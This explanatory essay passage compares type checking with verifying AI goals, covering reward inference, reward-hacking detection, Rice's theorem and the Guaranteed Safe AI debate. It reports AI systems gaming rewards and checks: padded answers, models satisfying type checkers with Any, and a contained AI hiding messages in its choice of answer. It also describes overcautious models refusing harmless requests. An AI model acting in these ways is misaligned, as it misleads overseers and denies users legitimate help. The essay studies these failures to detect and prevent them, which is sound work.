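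Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to narrow the candidates by focusing on difficult pairs. They call a pair a failure if the inferred reward ranks it wrongly or almost equally, and they add a second component to the reward that learns only from failures. They prove that these stricter requirements can only shrink the set of rewards that fit. But the smaller set isn't necessarily better, because the method assumes that the trained model's output is always the better of the two, and sometimes it is the more toxic one. The true reward ranks such a pair "wrongly", so giving the pair extra weight pushes the inferred reward away from the true one.

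Their experiments used 20,000 pairs for each model and models with 135 million to 410 million parameters. The table shows results for the largest model. A separation score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while a distance of 0 means that the inferred reward matches the known one up to scale and a constant:

| Method | Separation score | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inference | 0.885 | 0.709 |
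| Failures identified with true toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures identified from the inferred reward alone | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The last version separated the outputs best but was furthest from the known reward, although the paper's discussion describes it as the closest. A recovered reward can therefore get better at predicting which output a model prefers even as it describes what the model was rewarded for less accurately. The last version is also the only failure-based one that an auditor could use without labels for what the model was supposed to avoid.

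The inferred reward was still useful for training. A model trained on a failure-based reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard inference and 4% for the known reward.

### Looking for reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues also use the inferred reward to look for reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming. For example, a model may pad its answers because the reward model scores long ones higher. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the reward network's internal state into a small number of active features. Each feature raises or lowers the reward by a known amount. GPT-4o then describes what the texts that activate a feature have in common.

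To find the features responsible for hacking, they collect answers that people have identified as hacked and calculate for each feature

(average contribution in hacked answers − usual average contribution) / usual standard deviation

They flag a feature if it raises the reward of hacked answers and this score is above 2. Suppose repeating the question usually adds 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 in hacked answers. Its score is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.2 = 3, so they flag it. If giving a correct answer usually adds 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and adds 1.1 in hacked answers, its score is 0.33, so they don't flag it. Without the comparison to usual levels, correctness would have ranked above repetition because it adds more reward in hacked answers.

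In a model with a bias towards long answers, the 22 flagged features fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In an overcautious model, the 19 flagged features included stock refusals and hedging. The total contribution of the flagged features distinguished hacked from ordinary answers with a separation score of 0.86 to 0.91. Answer length alone scored 0.79 at detecting length bias, so the method improved on this obvious check, but not by a large margin.

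They then trained the overcautious model further, with a penalty for the flagged features. It refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about 91% of harmful ones.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 hacked answers to start, so someone must already have noticed the problem and be able to recognise it. The features don't show which of them are faults. For example, a caveat that is padding in an answer about holiday plans may be essential in an answer about medication.

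## Why are goals harder to check than types?

A type checker can find mistakes in a program without information about the program's purpose. No comparable tool can check whether a trained system has the goal its developers intended. Better tools can reduce the effort that checking takes, but they can't change the fact that the system doesn't contain the standard it is supposed to meet.

### Where the standard comes from

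A program's text and the rules of its language determine its types. Any compiler that follows those rules will infer the type (a → a) → a → a for twice, whatever its author had in mind. A goal depends on what people want. The same robot with the same software behaves correctly for an owner who allows speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour and incorrectly for one who allows only 30.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that human intentions don't provide a single, fixed target. People disagree about what the goal should be, nobody can observe an intention directly, and intentions change over time. AI systems may even cause the change. If daily contact with chatbots makes people more willing to let machines act for them, a system that broke their rules at launch may satisfy them a few years later, even if its software hasn't changed. By contrast, a program's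 types change only when someone edits the program or the language.

Großmann also warns against inferring the intention from the outcome. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, as its users wanted. If any later harm proved that a system had the wrong goal, this one could count as misaligned decades afterwards. Großmann recommends setting the standard in advance, as negligence law does when it judges people by what they could have known at the time.

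Type annotations can also express intentions. For example, developers may write "sequence" where the code suggests "list" so that they can change the code later. The annotation then records a plan that the code doesn't contain. A compiler can check whether the program has that type, but not whether the developers should have chosen it. Every question about an intended goal is like the second of these, so here goals differ from types in kind, not just in degree.

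### Too strict and too loose

Under Hindley–Milner, a program's principal type is the strongest statement about the program that the type language can express. We could look for a trained system's strongest specification in the same way. Let B be the set of all behaviours the system can produce, and treat a specification as the set of behaviours it accepts. The system meets a specification if that set contains B. The strongest specification it meets is therefore B itself, which includes the system's faults, and the weakest is the set of all possible behaviours.

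Suppose the delivery robot sometimes drives at 60, although its owner wants a limit of 40. Of the ten possible limits, the robot obeys 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The strictest of these is 60, and choosing it as the specification would count driving at 60 as correct. The intended limit isn't among them because the robot violates it. If the robot never drove faster than 30, it would obey the limit of 40, but nothing about the robot would distinguish 40 from the other limits it obeys.

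The principal type of a faulty program also describes the program as written. This is rarely harmful, because compilers use the type of `twice` to check how other code uses the function, not whether its author should have applied `f` five times. Some type systems also have no best type. Types and goals therefore differ only in degree in whether they have a best answer, and for both, the best description of a system may not be what anyone wanted.

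### Adding objectives together

A type checker checks a program by combining the types of its parts. In length("cat") + 1, length takes a String and returns an Int, so length("cat") is an Int, and so is the sum. The checker doesn't need to look inside length again.

Reward functions don't combine so reliably. Suppose one designer writes an objective for keeping a house warm on a winter night, and another writes one for fresh air:

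| Option | Warmth | Fresh air | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating on, windows shut | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Heating off, windows shut | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Heating off, windows open | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Heating on, windows open | 7 | 9 | 16 |

Under the warmth objective alone, the best option is to heat the house with the windows shut, and under the fresh-air objective alone, it is to open the windows and leave the heating off. Both options are acceptable to the designers. But if an engineer adds the two scores, the best option is to run the heating with the windows open, which wastes most of the heat. Neither designer wanted this, but neither had included a penalty for wasted fuel because the best option under their own objective didn't waste any. Testing each objective separately would therefore not have revealed the problem.

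Constraints combine better than objectives. If two constraints are sound, any correct behaviour satisfies both, so their combination is also sound. It also forbids everything that either constraint forbids. The problem in the house example arises because a high score on one objective can make up for a loss that neither objective measures.

Well-typed parts can also form a faulty program. If one function returns a price in euros, another expects dollars, and both use the type Real, the compiler will accept the program. The program has the type the compiler inferred, but that type doesn't guarantee a correct price. So this difference between types and goals is one of degree, and it is largest for goals expressed as rewards.

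### Mistakes that nothing reports

The compiler rejects `twice length "cat"` because two parts of the program contradict each other. A wrong goal may not contradict anything. If an owner enters a speed limit of 50 instead of 30, and engineers use that number for both training and testing, the robot will pass every test.

Wrong types can go unnoticed too. A compiler will accept Real as the type of someone's age if no code requires a whole number. Mistakes in goals can be easier to detect when people supply more than one kind of evidence. For example, if the owner also demonstrates the route and never exceeds 30, an engineer may notice the discrepancy.

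However, training can hide a mistake in the goal, because it fits a system to the stated goal whether or not that goal is right. Code that a programmer wrote for a purpose is evidence independent of its type annotations. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) relate this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so when a system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable for a system that is good at planning. Großmann cites experiments from 2023 in which optimising a substitute for the real objective first improved and then reduced performance on the real one.

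Types are vulnerable to the same pressure. When language models had to satisfy a type checker, some of their annotations passed because they used Any. Goals and types again differ in degree, depending on how much independent evidence remains after training.

### What no algorithm can check

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the program has it. A property is semantic if it depends only on the output a program gives for each input, if it gives one at all. For example, "doubles every number" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to safety,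 which concerns what a system does and not how its code is written.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "doubles every number". We could then find out whether any program M stops on any input w:

1. Write a new program T. When T receives a number x, it first runs M on w and ignores the result. Then it returns 2x.
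2. If M stops on w, T doubles every number. If M runs forever, T never returns anything.
3. Ask the checker whether T doubles every number. A "yes" means that M stops on w, and a "no" means that it doesn't.

This would solve the halting problem, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works for any other non-trivial semantic property that a program lacks if it never returns. We replace the doubling step with a program that has the property. If a program that never returns does have the property, as with "never returns a negative number", we use a program that lacks it instead, and the meanings of "yes" and "no" swap.

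The same obstacle applies to type checkers. A program that runs M on w and then adds true to true reaches the faulty addition only if M stops, so no algorithm can always determine whether a program will make such a mistake. A type checker instead does something easier. It checks whether the rules of the language give every part of the program a type. In a type-sound language, a program that passes this check can't make such mistakes, but a program that fails might not make one either. The checker rejects the program above even if M runs forever and the addition never happens. Rejecting some good programs allows the checker to always give an answer without accepting a bad one.

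A checker for goals could likewise reject every system that it can't prove acceptable. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in a reply to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the halting problem concerns programs in general, but engineers can design their own systems so that verification is possible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, also argues that such impossibility results don't rule out practical work on safety. But rejecting a good system creates more work when checking goals than when checking types. A programmer can often satisfy a type checker by rewriting a few lines, while a developer whose network fails may have to train it again, with no assurance that the next one will pass.

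*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that students look for products whose advertised claims would require deciding a non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs. This is a good way to spot exaggeration, but a company that verifies one particular system isn't making such a claim.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking a fixed, finite network with a limited set of inputs, because someone could in principle run the network on every input. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. Solvers don't have to try them one by one, but Großmann cites a proof that verifying simple properties of networks with ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs either zero or a positive number, is NP-complete. Every known general method can therefore take exponentially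 long in the worst case. For one idealised kind of transformer, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially too.

Such results don't separate goals from types either, because Hindley–Milner type inference can also take exponential time, as Harry Mairson proved in 1990. But type inference is fast on the programs people actually write, while large networks are hard to verify in practice as well as in theory. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds notes that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the mathematics, but he argues that the conclusions would then be irrelevant to the real model.

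Limits on what is computable therefore apply to checking both types and goals, and the resources required differ only in degree. Even if verification were instant and required no resources, someone would still have to specify which property to verify.

### Types that express more

Some types are much more expressive than the ones Hindley–Milner can infer. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes two kinds:

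- *Refinement types* add a condition to an ordinary type. For example, PositiveInt contains only whole numbers greater than zero.
- *Dependent types* can depend on values. A function that multiplies two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) can require the first to have as many columns as the second has rows. A program that tries to multiply a 2-by-3 matrix by another 2-by-3 matrix then fails to compile.

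With dependent types, a programmer could require a function to apply f exactly five times, and the compiler would reject a version that applied it twice. A type can also require a sorting function to return the numbers it received, in ascending order. Such a type completely specifies the function's result, but somebody has to write it and may leave something out. The sorting test in *The Specification Spectrum*, for example, checks only the order of the result, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

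The article points out that a full formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application. The application's verified parts also have to work with databases and other unverified software. Richer types therefore require more human work, just as language designers had to rely on annotations because type inference for System F is undecidable.

No sharp boundary separates a type from a formal specification of a goal. "Returns a whole number" constrains the result very little, "returns a whole number from 0 to 30" constrains it more, and a dependent type can express everything that matters about the result. In every case, the checker compares a program with a statement, and people have to decide whether the statement is the right one.

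### When the goal is about the world

Types describe values inside a program, while many goals concern events outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the world, we can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. This is enough to check "return the list in ascending order" but not "don't harm the patient", because a dose that cures one patient may poison another.

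Whether a system should help with a task may also depend on facts unavailable to both the system and its developers. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work seems harmless, but an undiscovered pathogen might rely on a very similar interaction, in which case the same knowledge could be dangerous.

Even a goal that concerns only other software can be hard to state. A commenter on Dickson's essay accepts that programmers can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database by sending a series of ordinary requests, they would need a model of every system it might contact, including bugs that nobody has found.

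Type soundness also depends on the world, because it assumes that the compiler and the computer chip work as intended. Dickson similarly points out that the developers of the Perseverance Mars lander's software had guarantees about the code, but none that the landing would succeed or that the computer wouldn't short-circuit. Goals and types therefore differ only in how much they depend on the world, though the difference is often very large. Engineers write the rules of a programming language and build chips to follow them, whereas researchers have to discover how patients and pathogens behave.

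### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to obtain guarantees about the world by stating the assumptions behind them explicitly. A "guaranteed safe" AI system in their sense has three components:

- *A world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain these effects are.
- *A safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- *A verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or sets a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

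For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked list of traffic and safety rules. The world model would cover roads, weather and other road users. Monitors would check the model's assumptions during the journey, and a simpler backup system would take over if those assumptions no longer held.

The proposal ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if someone implemented them successfully. Most ways of stating or recovering a goal fit somewhere on this scale:

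| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Training without any safety rule |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges | Preference labels |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A constitution with a language-model judge |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | "Avoid lava, and never recharge while wet" |
| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise concepts | "Brake if the specification network detects a stop sign" |
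| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | A language model's code contracts, after human review |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for safety as a whole | A complete rulebook for safe driving |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in every context | None exists |

Ordinary types would be at level 3, because they cover a few properties that are easy to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications become harder to write as systems take on more open-ended tasks. They don't yet regard reward learning as a reliable source of specifications, partly because even unlimited data is usually consistent with several reward functions.

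They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, such as "Keep the tank below 50 degrees." A system that has achieved this has no reason to go further. If the goal were "Keep the tank as cool as possible," a capable system could keep finding more extreme ways to improve its score.

### Objections to the world model

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem from showing that an AI system is safe to showing that its developers' world model matches reality closely enough.

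*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. People can be modelled in the same cautious way. A model might allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The verifier would then have to show that a car is safe whatever the pedestrian does within those limits.

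Allowing for every possibility can make a system too cautious. A car that has to be safe for every possible movement of every pedestrian may hardly move on a busy street. The problem is worse for conversation. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology for systems that may be skilled at manipulation. If the model allowed people to react to a sentence in any way, the verifier could approve almost nothing. The post itself concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots but suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains.

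Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven to meet its specification for n steps will actually meet it with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. They suggest running a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

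Another option is to verify only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from a wall, and needs 40 m to stop. The verifier can let an advanced controller drive while the backup could still stop the car, but must switch to the backup before the remaining distance falls below 40 m. The verifier never has to check the advanced controller's plans. This works only if the backup can reach a safe state and someone has specified that state correctly.

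Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. Writing these assumptions down makes them easier to criticise, but they may still be false.

### Objections to the specification

Critics also doubt that a formal specification can capture what people mean by safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the specification needn't capture everything people want. Engineers can specify which states a particular system must avoid, and use AI to search for gaps by generating surprising examples. Other approaches have the same problem, and a formal specification can at least be inspected. These are good reasons to prefer an explicit specification to a hidden one, but they don't show that the explicit one will be right.

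The dispute over DNA synthesis illustrates the trade-off. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should first verify that it is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply suggests checking only whether any protein encoded by a virus could help it enter a human cell. This rule would block some helpful gene therapies, much as a type checker rejects some good programs, but it would accept a virus that infected only wheat unless it was extended to cover crops.

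In the comments on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the approach "vaporware" and complains that its advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but the most advanced AI when arguing that they are urgent. Closed domains have produced real successes. Ammann's 2026 research plan, *Safeguarded AI*, cites formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter. But people had designed that software for verification, so its success is weak evidence that the approach would work on large trained networks.

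Dalrymple now describes a narrow use for the most capable AI systems. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use inside a containment vessel. The AI would receive only problems with a single correct answer, and would have to prove its answer correct. If there were several correct answers, it could send a hidden message through its choice among them. A request for a protective mask would therefore need to specify cost, weight and filtering efficiency, plus perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as a preference for the smoothest shape.

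Dalrymple thinks this is technically feasible wherever people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard, but he no longer expects countries to agree to use AI only in such ways. He estimates that tasks with specifiable, unique solutions generate 5% to 12% of GDP, which would mean the method doesn't apply to most economic activity.

Dalrymple developed these ideas at ARIA, a British research agency. Nora Ammann now directs ARIA's £59 million programme on them. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says the programme stopped funding specialised AI because general models were improving faster than expected. It now concentrates on tools for modelling and verification, and on cybersecurity. ARIA expects proofs to be harder for AI systems to game than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a proof covers only the property in the specification,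 so a system can still exploit anything the specification leaves out.

Ammann argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit. Her plan includes tools to help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions. No verifier can determine which risks people are willing to accept or how to combine their preferences when they disagree, and the plan lists this as an open problem.
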